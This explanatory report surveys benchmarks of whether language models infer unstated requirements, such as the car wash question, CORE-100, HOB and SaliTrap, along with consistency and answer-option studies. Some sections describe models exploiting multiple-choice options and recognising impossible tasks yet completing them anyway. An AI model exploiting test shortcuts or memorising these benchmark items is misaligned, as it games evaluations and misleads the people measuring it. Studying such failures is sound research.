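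Readers disagree about what a text implies, so the writer also has to check the clue itself. Asking separately what left the feathers would show whether people and models draw the intended inference. If a model says "crows" but still chooses the good harvest, it has failed to use the clue. If it says "blackbirds", which is a fair reading of the clue, the problem may be with the item.

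## Experiments that add or remove an unstated requirement

In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away, and all four recommended walking. The trip's stated purpose is to wash the car, but the reader has to infer that the car must be there. An unstated condition that decides the answer, like this one, is a hidden requirement.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked 53 models the car wash question, with "drive" and "walk" as the only options. When each model answered once, 11 chose "drive". In a second test, each model answered ten times. Five chose "drive" every time and 33 never did.

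A model can choose "drive" without taking the car into account. Two of the eleven models, Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Pro, justified driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 meters. In the second test, Sonar repeated this argument every time but concluded that walking was better. A model might also choose "drive" because of a general bias toward driving. A tester can check for this bias by asking whether to walk or drive to the same car wash to buy a gift card, where the right answer is "walk".

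Most tests of hidden requirements leave out this second question. *BrainBench* (2026) extends the car wash question into a larger set of brainteasers. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes 500 everyday two-option questions in which an implied requirement makes the tempting option wrong. A model that habitually rejects the tempting option could do well on such questions without working out any requirement.

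### Scoring pairs of questions

Li, Zhang and colleagues ask every question in two versions, one in which the requirement applies and one in which a small edit removes it. They then measure how often a model chooses the action that the requirement calls for, such as driving:

p_A = how often the model chooses this action when the requirement applies

p_R = how often it chooses the same action when the requirement has been removed

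selectivity (S) = p_A − p_R

A model can make two kinds of error. Under-application, 1 − p_A, means missing a requirement that applies, such as walking to get the car washed. Over-application, p_R, means acting on a requirement that doesn't apply, such as driving to buy the gift card. The balanced score is the average accuracy on the two versions:

balanced score = (p_A + 1 − p_R) ÷ 2 = (1 + S) ÷ 2

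GPT-5.4, for example, chose the required action 91.6% of the time when the requirement applied and 30.6% of the time when it didn't. Its selectivity is 0.916 − 0.306 = 0.61, and its balanced score is 80.5%. It would have scored 91.6%, or 11.1 points higher, on a benchmark with only the versions where the requirement applied. This difference is always half the gap between the two error rates, here (30.6 − 8.4) / 2.

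A model that always answers "drive" has a p_A of 100%, but its selectivity is zero and its balanced score is 50%. Random guessing between two options gives the same selectivity and balanced score.

The balanced score gives both errors equal weight, although they may have very different consequences. Someone who drives 50 meters to buy a gift card still gets the gift card, while someone who walks to the car wash can't get the car washed. Equal weights make sense for measuring whether a model responds to the requirement, but less sense for measuring how much harm its advice would do.

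### Ten models on CORE-100

CORE-100 is a set of 100 such scenarios. In one, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough to carry. The goal, the question and the two options stay the same. The two versions of a scenario differ in length by a quarter of a word on average and by at most two words.

A language model drafted the texts, but human ratings determined the right answers. Five raters judged each version, and no rater saw two versions of the same scenario in the same round. A scenario entered the set only if at least four of the five raters agreed on the action for each version and the agreed action differed between the two versions. Two other people checked that only the intended fact had changed. The final set contains 100 of the 141 candidate scenarios.

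Ten models answered each question seven times in July 2026:

| Test taker | Required action when it applies (p_A) | Same action when it doesn't (p_R) | Selectivity | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.88 | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 12.1% | 0.84 | 92.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 0.83 | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 18.4% | 0.82 | 90.8% |
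| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7% | 19.2% | 0.80 | 89.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 22.6% | 0.71 | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.1% | 24.9% | 0.65 | 82.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 23.7% | 0.64 | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.61 | 80.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.41 | 70.5% |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.87 | 93.3% |

All ten models over-applied requirements more often than they missed them (22% versus 6% on average). Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, so it ranks first on the usual measure, but it ranks fourth on the balanced score. The order of the top models is uncertain because the 95% ranges for selectivity overlap for DeepSeek V4 Pro (0.82 to 0.92) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.74 to 0.89).

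The human scores are somewhat inflated because the same ratings determined which scenarios entered the set. At least four of five raters had to agree on every version, so the raters' p_A could not be below 80% or their p_R above 20%, which guaranteed them a selectivity of at least 0.6. New raters would probably score lower than 0.87, so DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead of 0.01 over the raters is weak evidence of how it compares with people, and the other models may be closer to human performance than they seem.

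Selectivity is also closely related to all-correct consistency. If each pair counts as a group of two items, then:

all-correct consistency = S + share of pairs with both answers wrong

To get both versions wrong, a model would have to walk to get the car washed and drive to buy the gift card. When Li, Zhang and colleagues took each model's most common answer to each version, this pattern appeared only once across all ten models. Llama 4 Scout's consistency was therefore 41%, the same as its selectivity and below its independence baseline of about 50%. It probably fell below the baseline because a habit of choosing the same action gets one answer right and the other wrong, as a preference for happy endings would on *Possible Stories*.

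CORE-100 includes five kinds of requirement. In the first kind, something has to be present, like the car at the car wash. In the others, the chosen means may be unable to do the job, a precondition may fail, a place may not offer the service, or a necessary step or opening time may interfere. The models chose the required action 73% of the time when something had to be present and 92 to 100% of the time for the other kinds. The 16 scenarios of the first kind account for about 69% of all missed requirements. On these scenarios, 47% of GPT-5.4's answers and 28% of Llama 4 Scout's were correct, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors. Over-application was about equally common for all five kinds.

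### One clause that states the requirement

CORE-100 also has two longer versions of the question in which the requirement applies. One adds a clause that states the requirement, such as the couch's weight, and the other adds the matched irrelevant clause, such as the remark about its fabric. Comparing them gives the gain from stating the requirement:

gain = accuracy with the requirement stated − accuracy with the irrelevant clause

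The results cover 97 scenarios because raters had problems with an added clause in the other three. The last column, calculated for this report, shows what share of the errors disappeared.

| Model | Irrelevant clause | Requirement stated | Gain (points) | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.6% | 96.7% | +16.1 | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 86.0% | 98.4% | +12.4 | 89% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.9% | 98.6% | +10.7 | 88% |
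| GPT-5.4 | 90.4% | 97.0% | +6.6 | 69% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 94.6% | 100.0% | +5.4 | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97.6% | 100.0% | +2.4 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.4% | 95.0% | +1.6 | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9% | 100.0% | +1.1 | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 100.0% | +0.7 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 99.0% | −1.0 | – |

The three models that most often missed the requirement gained the most. The other models gained little, mainly because they had few errors to fix. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an exception because it still made most of its errors when the requirement was stated, though these came from only a handful of scenarios. Adding the irrelevant clause changed accuracy by only −2.3 to +0.1 points.

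Most models could therefore draw the right conclusion once they were given the fact. When it was unstated, they may not have thought of it, or may have given it too little weight. Unlike the fabric clause, stating that a couch is heavy also hints that weight matters.

The test covers only the less common type of error. Li, Zhang and colleagues did not add a clause to the versions without the requirement, so nobody knows whether saying that the lamp is light would have made models less likely to apply the requirement where it doesn't hold.

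Stating a related fact may help much less than stating the requirement itself. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times under each of several instructions. The model never chose driving when it was told only to act as an expert adviser. It chose driving in 6 of 20 trials when a user profile also said the car was parked in the driveway. The model still had to work out why the car's location mattered.

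### Changing the distance

In a separate experiment, Li, Zhang and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash to change how tempting it was to walk. They asked seven open-weight models whether to walk or drive at 14 distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. For comparison, they asked the same question about going for coffee, where the right choice depends on the distance.

Instead of collecting written answers, they read the probability each model gave to "walk" and "drive" as its next word:

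score = ln(probability of "walk" ÷ probability of "drive")

A positive score means that the model assigns a higher probability to "walk" than to "drive", and a score of zero means that the two are equally likely. At a score of +2.2, "walk" is about nine times as likely as "drive".

If the requirement settled the matter, the score for the car wash would be negative at every distance. For six of the seven models it was positive at short distances:

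| Model | Coffee, 10 m | Car wash, 10 m | Average difference over all distances | Shortest tested distance at which it favors driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
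| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

Needing the car at the destination shifted every model's score toward driving, but usually not by enough to outweigh the model's tendency to recommend walking for short distances. GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly at every distance because its initial tendency to recommend walking was weak. The requirement shifted its score by about as much as it shifted the scores of models that failed. Qwen3-4B's score shifted the most, but it still recommended walking at 500 meters.

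Li, Zhang and colleagues also point out that the car wash and coffee curves have the same shape, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97. The car wash scores are positive at the shortest distances, which is stronger evidence than the correlations. Any two curves that fall steadily with distance will be highly correlated, and a model could sensibly become more certain about driving as the distance grows.

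These scores measure which answer a model favors before it writes any reasoning, and its written answers may differ. GPT-OSS-120B favored driving for all six wordings of the car wash question in this experiment, but chose driving in only one of ten tries in Wunderlich's test, where models also had to give their reasoning.

The tempting option also influenced models more in some tasks than in others. When the researchers changed the price of a cheaper shop that couldn't provide the service, five of six models chose correctly at every price, although their preferences still shifted with the price.

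### The 500 prompts of HOB

The Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), also by Li, Zhang and colleagues, covers more situations with less control. Its 500 questions include 142 with a hidden requirement, 141 rewrites without it, and further variants and controls. Fourteen models answered in free text, and a language model graded the answers. Average accuracy on the questions with a hidden requirement was 84.2%, but only 61.5% when the requirement was that something be present.

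For 19 scenarios, HOB varies the strength of the tempting cue. In the car wash scenario, the car wash is 50 meters away in one version, a ten-minute walk in another and two miles away in a third. Average accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.1% to 84.3% as the cue weakened. Some of this rise may be unrelated to the requirement, since many people would drive two miles even for an errand that doesn't require a car.

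HOB also has 97 variants meant to differ in how explicit the requirement is, but the question changes too, so they can't isolate the effect of stating the requirement. The implicit version asks whether to walk or drive to get the car washed. The explicit version says that the car is parked at home and asks, "How do I get the car to the car wash?" This question states that the car has to get there and no longer offers a choice between walking and driving. A higher score on the explicit version could come from the stated requirement, the easier question or the different format.

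Accuracy fell to 73.9% on the rewrites without a requirement. This might suggest over-application, but many of those rewrites changed much more than one fact. Only 4 of the 100 pairs the researchers checked met the standard they later set for CORE-100.

### SaliTrap's impossible tasks

SaliTrap, introduced in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* in July 2026, has 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out as described. In one, the user asks for the number of trips, the cost and a schedule for a worker who has to move 300 kilograms of sand by hand using an open funnel, which the sand would fall through. In another, a customer wants to pay a supermarket with tokens from an amusement park.

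The models write free-form answers and pass only if they identify the problem and decline to plan around it. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest pass rate of the 12 models, 54.8%, and eight models were below 30%.

These rates, including the 54.8% pass rate, don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because the makers selected questions that models failed. They gave each draft to one of four strong models and kept it only if that model failed. When the model noticed the problem in a natural-sounding request, a language model rewrote the request to hide the problem better. The makers then tested successful drafts five more times and favored those that produced the worst failures. The four models used for selection are also among the 12 in the results, which may have lowered their scores relative to the others.

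To pass an item, a model must both identify the problem and decline the task. GLM-5.1 passed only 27.1% of the items, but on another 44.0% it identified the problem early and did the calculation anyway. It therefore identified the problem early on 71.1% of the items, more than any other model. Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 68.3%, but its pass rate was far higher than GLM-5.1's.

SaliTrap also doesn't include matching requests that are possible, such as moving the sand with a bucket, so a model that objected to every request and gave a plausible explanation might score very well.

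### Whether models know the requirement they miss

The makers of SaliTrap wanted to know whether models lacked the necessary knowledge or failed to use it. They took the cases in which four models had noticed the problem but done the task anyway, and asked again in three ways. One warned that the task might be impossible. Another said outright that the request contained an impossible premise. The last dropped the task and asked only whether the key fact was realistic. The table shows how often the answers now passed:

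| Second request | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | GLM-5.1 | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 60.1% | 89.6% | 98.8% | 92.9% |
| Outright statement | 95.5% | 90.4% | 98.9% | 92.8% |
| Key fact alone | 94.1% | 91.3% | 96.5% | 90.1% |

The researchers conclude that the way a task is framed suppresses knowledge that models have. But the test covers only cases in which the models had already noticed the problem, so they could be expected to know about it. Cases in which a model did the whole calculation without objecting would be more informative, and these made up 28.6% to 60.0% of the answers, depending on the model. The test also included no true statements about possible tasks, so a model that called every suspicious-looking claim unrealistic would have done well on the last version.

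In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) searched the internal activity of two open-weight models for knowledge of the requirement, using 100 scenarios from HOB. They trained a simple classifier to tell from this activity whether a model had read a question with the requirement or without it. The classifier was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 50% for guessing. However, it may have detected other differences in wording, because the two versions of a question in HOB often differ by many words.

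The researchers then copied part of a model's internal activity from a question that stated the requirement into its processing of one that didn't. In Qwen3-14B, this moved the decision strongly toward the right answer, by 6.4 on the logarithmic scale used for the distance experiment. The copied activity had little effect on questions without the requirement, so it did more than push the model toward one action. In GPT-OSS-20B, the same procedure changed almost nothing. The evidence that the model has the information but fails to use it is therefore stronger for Qwen3-14B, although copying activity at a single point may have been too limited a test for GPT-OSS-20B.

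### Why prompts help in some tests and not in others

Simple changes to the prompt can greatly improve results on the car wash question. In Jo's experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, one prompt required the model to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order. The model then chose driving in 17 of 20 tries, but it never did so without this structure. It described the task as something to do with the car in all 17 of those tries, and as getting the person to the car wash in the three failures.

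Prompts also helped on SaliTrap. Three different instructions to question whether a task was possible raised the pass rates of GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 18 to 31 points.

On CORE-100, Li, Zhang and colleagues tried three prompts on four models. They chose the twelve comparisons and the statistical test before running the analysis. The table shows how much each prompt changed selectivity:

| Model | Think step by step | List the necessary conditions | Break the goal into steps or resources |
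|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 |

Only the gain of 0.041 for DeepSeek R1 remained statistically significant after a correction for making twelve comparisons. Half of the changes were negative.

On the car wash question and SaliTrap, the requirement always matters, so a prompt that makes a model answer "drive" or object more often will raise its score, even if the model gets worse at telling when the requirement applies. CORE-100, by contrast, subtracts the cases in which a model applies the requirement wrongly. The effect of this subtraction was clearest with a fourth prompt, which asked models to imagine that the most important resource or place was unavailable. DeepSeek R1's accuracy when the requirement applied barely changed, but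 its over-application rose by 31 points and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

A combined score can also hide which questions improved. Asking Llama 4 Scout to list the necessary conditions raised the share of all HOB questions it answered correctly in all ten tries from 51.2% to 57.8%. The share fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on questions with a hidden requirement, but rose from 28.4% to 58.2% on questions without one.

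But paired scoring doesn't fully explain why the prompts failed on CORE-100. Even when the requirement applied, the three main prompts changed accuracy by only −5.4 to +3.3 points. Some models had little room to improve, such as Claude Opus 4.6, which was already at 100%. But GPT-5.4 missed the requirement in about half of its answers when something had to be present, and each prompt still raised its overall accuracy on questions with a requirement by only 0.4 points.

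The answer format may be part of the reason. CORE-100 asks models to put their choice on the first line, which could prevent a model from using the reasoning that the prompt asks for. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, found a similar problem with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the four-part structure alone, the model answered correctly 100 times out of 100. With the structure inside the longer prompt of a job interview coaching product, which told the model to lead with specifics, it answered correctly 0 times out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another. In a separate trial, the model began with "Short answer: Walk" and only then worked out that the car had to be there.

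Models that reason privately before writing an answer should be less affected by the format. DeepSeek R1 reasons this way and had the only confirmed gain, but GPT-OSS-120B does too and did not improve. Jo's second study also did not test Claude Sonnet 4.6 without the four-part structure, so the newer model might have answered correctly anyway.

The single-question results don't carry over reliably to other models either. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, repeated the test on the small model Qwen3-8B. The model recommended walking in 85% of tries without special instructions and in 100% with the four-part structure. Letting it reason at length first didn't change either figure.

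The large gains need a test on paired questions. Jo's four-part prompt might help Claude Sonnet 4.5 identify why the car is needed, or it might make the model more likely to recommend driving in general. Asking about the gift card with the same prompt would help distinguish these explanations. For SaliTrap, a researcher could replace the funnel with a bucket and check whether the prompts that raised the pass rate also made models refuse a reasonable job.

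## Repeated runs and altered answer options

Models change some of their answers even when the information in the question stays the same, so a wrong answer to one of Cindy's questions may be only a chance error. If a model has a 90% chance of getting any item right and its errors are purely random, it would get at least one item wrong in 27% of groups of three on a single run. If it answered each item five times and the majority answer counted, that figure would fall below 3%. A tester has to allow for chance errors before attributing a low consistency rate to unstated facts.

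### Asking the same question again

The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At the lowest temperature that Pinhanez and colleagues tried, small models typically gave the same answer at least nine times in ten on 50 to 80% of general-knowledge questions. Three larger models did so on 96 to 99% of the questions.

Accuracy barely reflects this instability. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers were unstable on 21% of the questions, but its accuracy typically varied by only 0.2 points between runs because gains on some questions canceled losses on others. The larger Llama-3.3-70B mostly repeated its errors. It was wrong about 19.5% of the time, and on 18% of the questions it gave the same wrong answer at least nine times. The models had to give a letter immediately, so these results don't show how stable their answers would be if they reasoned first.

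Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested models that reason before answering. The LSAT is the admission test for American law schools and has five options per question. Ku used 77 questions from a test published after the models' training data ended and 1,037 questions from ten older tests. Each model answered every question five times. The six stronger models gave the same answer all five times on 92 to 97% of the newer questions and 89 to 95% of the older ones. Two small models did so on only 22 to 38% of the newer questions and 35 to 45% of the older ones.

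Ku also checked whether the most common of the five answers was better than the first. For the 1,037 questions, Ku's percentages imply these counts:

| Model | First answer wrong | Corrected by the vote | Made wrong by the vote | Five identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28 | 18 | 0 | 92.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30 | 13 | 4 | 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 14 | 3 | 93.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30 | 9 | 2 | 94.9% |
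| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29 | 14 | 2 | 92.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 57 | 11 | 7 | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 374 | 99 | 48 | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 428 | 98 | 58 | 35.3% |

Ku concludes that the stronger models' errors are deterministic. This is roughly right for the 77 questions, where the vote left 12 of 17 errors uncorrected, but too strong for the larger set, where the vote corrected 79 of 199, including most of GPT-5's. Many of the errors were slips, though there were few errors overall.

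Slips on this scale would explain little of the inconsistency on MixRea. Voting raised GPT-5's accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0%. If errors were independent, that gain would raise the expected share of three-question groups answered entirely correctly from 92% to 97%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only about one percentage point of accuracy from voting, but it failed more than half of MixRea's stories.

The comparison has a weakness, because a model that is nearly always right has little room to vary. Answers may be less stable on harder or vaguer questions. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, gave the same verdict three times on only 79.7% of the hospital cases described earlier. Measuring how much of MixRea's inconsistency is random would require running its items several times.

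Extra steps can also make answers less stable. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), GPT-5 gave the same answer in three runs on 93.6% of 203 logic problems, and DeepSeek-R1 on 92.1%. When GPT-5 had to translate the premises into formal logic in a separate first stage, it gave the same answer on only 71.9%. The translations differed between runs, sometimes using "some" in one and "all" in another. Filling in an unstated fact is also an extra step, so items that require it may produce more random variation than items that state everything.

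A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports agreement of 92.3% to 100% across three runs for the models it tested. Luna Decisions gave the same answers in all three runs but was only 89.1% accurate, so repeating the questions would not have exposed any of its errors.

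### Changing only the options

Ku also shuffled the answer options. GPT-5 switched between right and wrong on only 5 of the 1,037 questions. DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B lost 150 correct answers and gained 158, so its accuracy barely changed even though almost 30% of its results did. Shuffling may have contributed little to these changes, since the model also changed many answers when Ku repeated the questions without shuffling.

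Cavalin and colleagues altered the options more heavily, making 26 versions of each question in MedQA, a set of American medical licensing questions. Some versions reorder the options, some replace a wrong option with "none of the above", and some pair the right option with a single wrong one. Every version keeps the right option. GPT-4o got 85% of the original questions right and 73% right in all 26 versions. The researchers' adjusted score, which multiplies accuracy by the Consistency Index, was 0.74.

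A drop of 12 points is small for such a strict test. GPT-4o averaged 90% accuracy across all versions. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have got all 26 versions right on only about 6% of the questions. Its errors were therefore heavily concentrated on particular questions.

Smaller models fell much further. Pinhanez and colleagues had tested three of the same models on the same questions without changing anything, which makes it possible to compare random variation with the effect of the options:

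| Model | Accuracy on the original questions | Right in at least 9 of 10 identical runs, low temperature | The same, high temperature | Right in all 26 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedLlama3 | 74% | 71% | 67% | 18% |
| Bio-Medical Llama 3 | 73% | 66% | 48% | 31% |
| BioMistral | 38% | 25% | 7% | 11% |

MedLlama3 rarely changed its answer when the question stayed the same, but it got only 18% of questions right in all 26 versions. Part of the difference comes from requiring every version to be right, since a model with a 99% chance of being right each time would get all 26 right only 77% of the time. Applying that rate to the 71% of questions that MedLlama3 answered reliably gives about 55%, far above 18%. Most of its inconsistency therefore seems to come from the altered options. Random variation could explain all of BioMistral's inconsistency if the temperature was high.

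Cocchieri and colleagues compared the seven versions of each medical question described earlier, using two metrics. ReAcc measures whether a model is right every time, and ReCon measures whether it gives the same answer every time. The last column gives the independence baseline for seven versions at the model's average accuracy.

| Model | Average accuracy | ReAcc | ReCon | Independence baseline for ReAcc |
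|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 58.0% | 62.8% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7% | 54.1% | 61.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 45.6% | 50.7% | 25% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 35.8% | 39.8% | 14% |
| MedGemma-4B | 52.1% | 3.3% | 6.2% | 1% |

All five models beat the baseline, so their errors too were concentrated on certain questions. Models with extra medical training were no more reliable than general ones.

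Most of the gap between GPT-5-mini's accuracy and its ReAcc comes from trouble with one kind of option, rather than from answers that change with every alteration. Its accuracy was 64.1% when "None of the provided options" replaced the right answer, and between 80.8% and 90.6% in the other six versions, so its ReAcc could not exceed 64.1%. Of the questions it got right in the "none" version, it got about 90% right in all the others. Cocchieri and colleagues ran each version only once, so some of the remaining failures may be one-off errors.

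### When "none of the others" is right

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, studied this replacement on its own. They replaced the right option with "None of the other answers" in 13,346 questions from MMLU, which is public, and 950 questions from unpublished Spanish university entrance exams. A model can no longer succeed by recognizing the right answer and has to reject every other option. These are the accuracies in each test's original language:

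| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, "none" is right | Spanish exams, original | Spanish exams, "none" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 93% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 84% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 77% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 89% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 68% | 10% |

The researchers take the losses as evidence that models rely on memorized answers. Most of the models in the table lose less on the unpublished exams, which fits this explanation. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9% is well below the 25% expected from random guessing, so it must have been biased against the new option. The researchers also suggest that models learn during training that "none of the others" is usually wrong. A model with this bias could work out the correct answer, detect that it is missing, and still choose another option.

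Adding items where "none" is wrong helps to separate the habit from ignorance. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) used both kinds of item. DeepSeek-R1-70B chose "none" 58% of the time when it was right and 6% when it was wrong. The model clearly responded to whether the right answer was present, but it still missed 42% of the cases where it was absent.

The models in the table are from early 2025 or before. *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2026) reports that recent models trained to reason lose substantially less accuracy, and that a model's size does not reliably predict how much accuracy it loses.

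### Using the options as clues

Seeing the answer options can also help a model answer correctly. Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without the options shown. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) typically scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could see the options before reasoning. OpenAI's o3 gained less because it already got 77.3% right without them.

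Lucky guesses account for only part of the gain from adding answer options. If o3 had guessed among four options whenever it didn't know the answer, its score would have risen to 83%, but nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options. The models could also have worked out an answer and picked the closest option, but the researchers saw this in only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model went from wrong to right with options. Some of the gain may come from strict grading, since a program compared the answers given without options to the key and could have rejected a correct answer in an unexpected form.

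Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer options, without the questions. All of them beat random guessing, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. Raman and colleagues also tested models with only the options, and all but one of the reasoning models scored above 80% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge with two options per question.

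Making the wrong options harder does not reliably prevent models from answering correctly from the options alone. Given only the options, models usually did worse on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, than on MMLU, but the reasoning models still did better on MMLU-Pro than the other models did on MMLU.

### How a shortcut affects an item group

In one of Balepur and colleagues' examples, a shortcut works on a question but fails when one answer option is changed. The question, which the model couldn't see, asks what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, also a correct answer, the model picked the glass bottle as the odd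 one out.

Suppose a benchmark consists of such pairs. A model uses the shortcut on 30% of them, getting the original right and the edited item wrong. It answers the other pairs without the shortcut and gets 90% of their items right. Its accuracy is then 93% on the originals and 63% on the edited items, and it gets both right in 57% of the pairs, slightly below the independence baseline of 61%. MixRea's scores are above their baseline, so shortcuts that succeed on one item and fail on another are unlikely to be the main influence on them, unless something else makes answers about the same story tend to be right or wrong together.

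MixRea's options may contain a different clue, which is that the right option has the most in common with the others. A model could use this to answer without reading the story. In the invented example, three options mention spikes on the fence and two say that something eats the vegetables, but only the right option includes both. The overlap would be easy to find when the options repeat the same words and harder when they rephrase them, so the clue might work on only some of a story's items. Running MixRea with the options alone would show how much it helps.

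The conference summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* reports that the wrong option a model chooses is often misleading about its actual mistake. This is another reason for caution about MixRea's error labels, which depend entirely on the chosen option.

### Whether using the options is cheating

Balepur and colleagues argue that a model's ability to choose the right answer without seeing the question is not always a flaw. They read 180 of the models' written explanations and found that some relied on superficial clues, such as one number looking "messier" than the rest. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When models tried to reconstruct an ARC question, their guess matched the real one in 83% of the cases where they chose the right option and 9% of the cases where they chose a wrong one. Students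 with partial knowledge use similar methods, which draw on abilities the test is supposed to measure.

This defense is reasonable but has two limits. The researchers could not rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training. The written explanations also may not reflect how a model reached its answer, although they passed three checks, including one in which another model had to predict the answer from the explanation.

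How much the shortcuts matter depends on what someone wants to claim. Ruling out false options is evidence of what a model knows. It is weaker evidence that the model would find the answer unaided, which matters because people asking for advice seldom supply four options that include the right one. Raman and colleagues recommend letting a model reason before it sees the options. They found that multiple-choice scores were then a good guide to performance without options.

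### Near-perfect tests and everyday inferences

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 98.6% of Ku's 1,037 LSAT questions correctly but only 67.9% of MixRea's items, so its MixRea score is a poor guide to the hardest reasoning it can do. Some LSAT questions also involve unstated information. In one, an argument treats playing cards as paper currency, and DeepSeek-R1 correctly identified the assumption that the cards were made of paper. But LSAT test takers are told to find the missing assumption, whereas people who ask about the car wash don't mention that anything has been left out.

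Mathematics provides a stronger example. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was found with the company's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (*Understanding AI*, 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it using software that checks every step (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Failures on car wash questions could not have shown that language models were incapable of such a proof.

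Neither achievement shows that everyday inferences are reliable. Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 questions of the newest LSAT correctly once, but its other runs on the same questions scored between 96.1% and 98.7%. A model needs to find a proof only once, and a computer can reject the failed attempts. Someone asking for practical advice usually gets one answer and has no such check. Pass@k is therefore the relevant measure for proofs, while the measure for advice is closer to pass^k.

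## How people score on comparable questions

Recent experiments that gave people and models the same questions suggest that people often aren't highly consistent, even on simple everyday questions. A low consistency rate may therefore not mean that a test taker can't reason. Like models, people change their answers because of details that should make no difference, though not always the same details.

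### Soup on the table, soup on the stove

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave people and 46 language models short questions about a character called Ali. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The right answer is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove. Other questions state the outcome and ask for the cause, such as where the soup must have been if it got colder. People usually got these right but often got the first version wrong.

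The 433 questions were of 11 kinds, and each had two options. The researchers recruited 162 online workers and kept 142, leaving out those who failed attention checks or averaged under a second per answer. Each person answered 55 questions. Their mean accuracy was 71%, compared with 50% for guessing. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%.

Human accuracy varied with the content of the question:

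| Easier version | Accuracy | Harder version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An action changes an object's state | 92% | The action leaves the object unchanged | 79% |
| An action moves an object | 88% | The action doesn't move it | 70% |
| Compass direction of a distant place | 64% | Compass direction of a nearby object | 58% |
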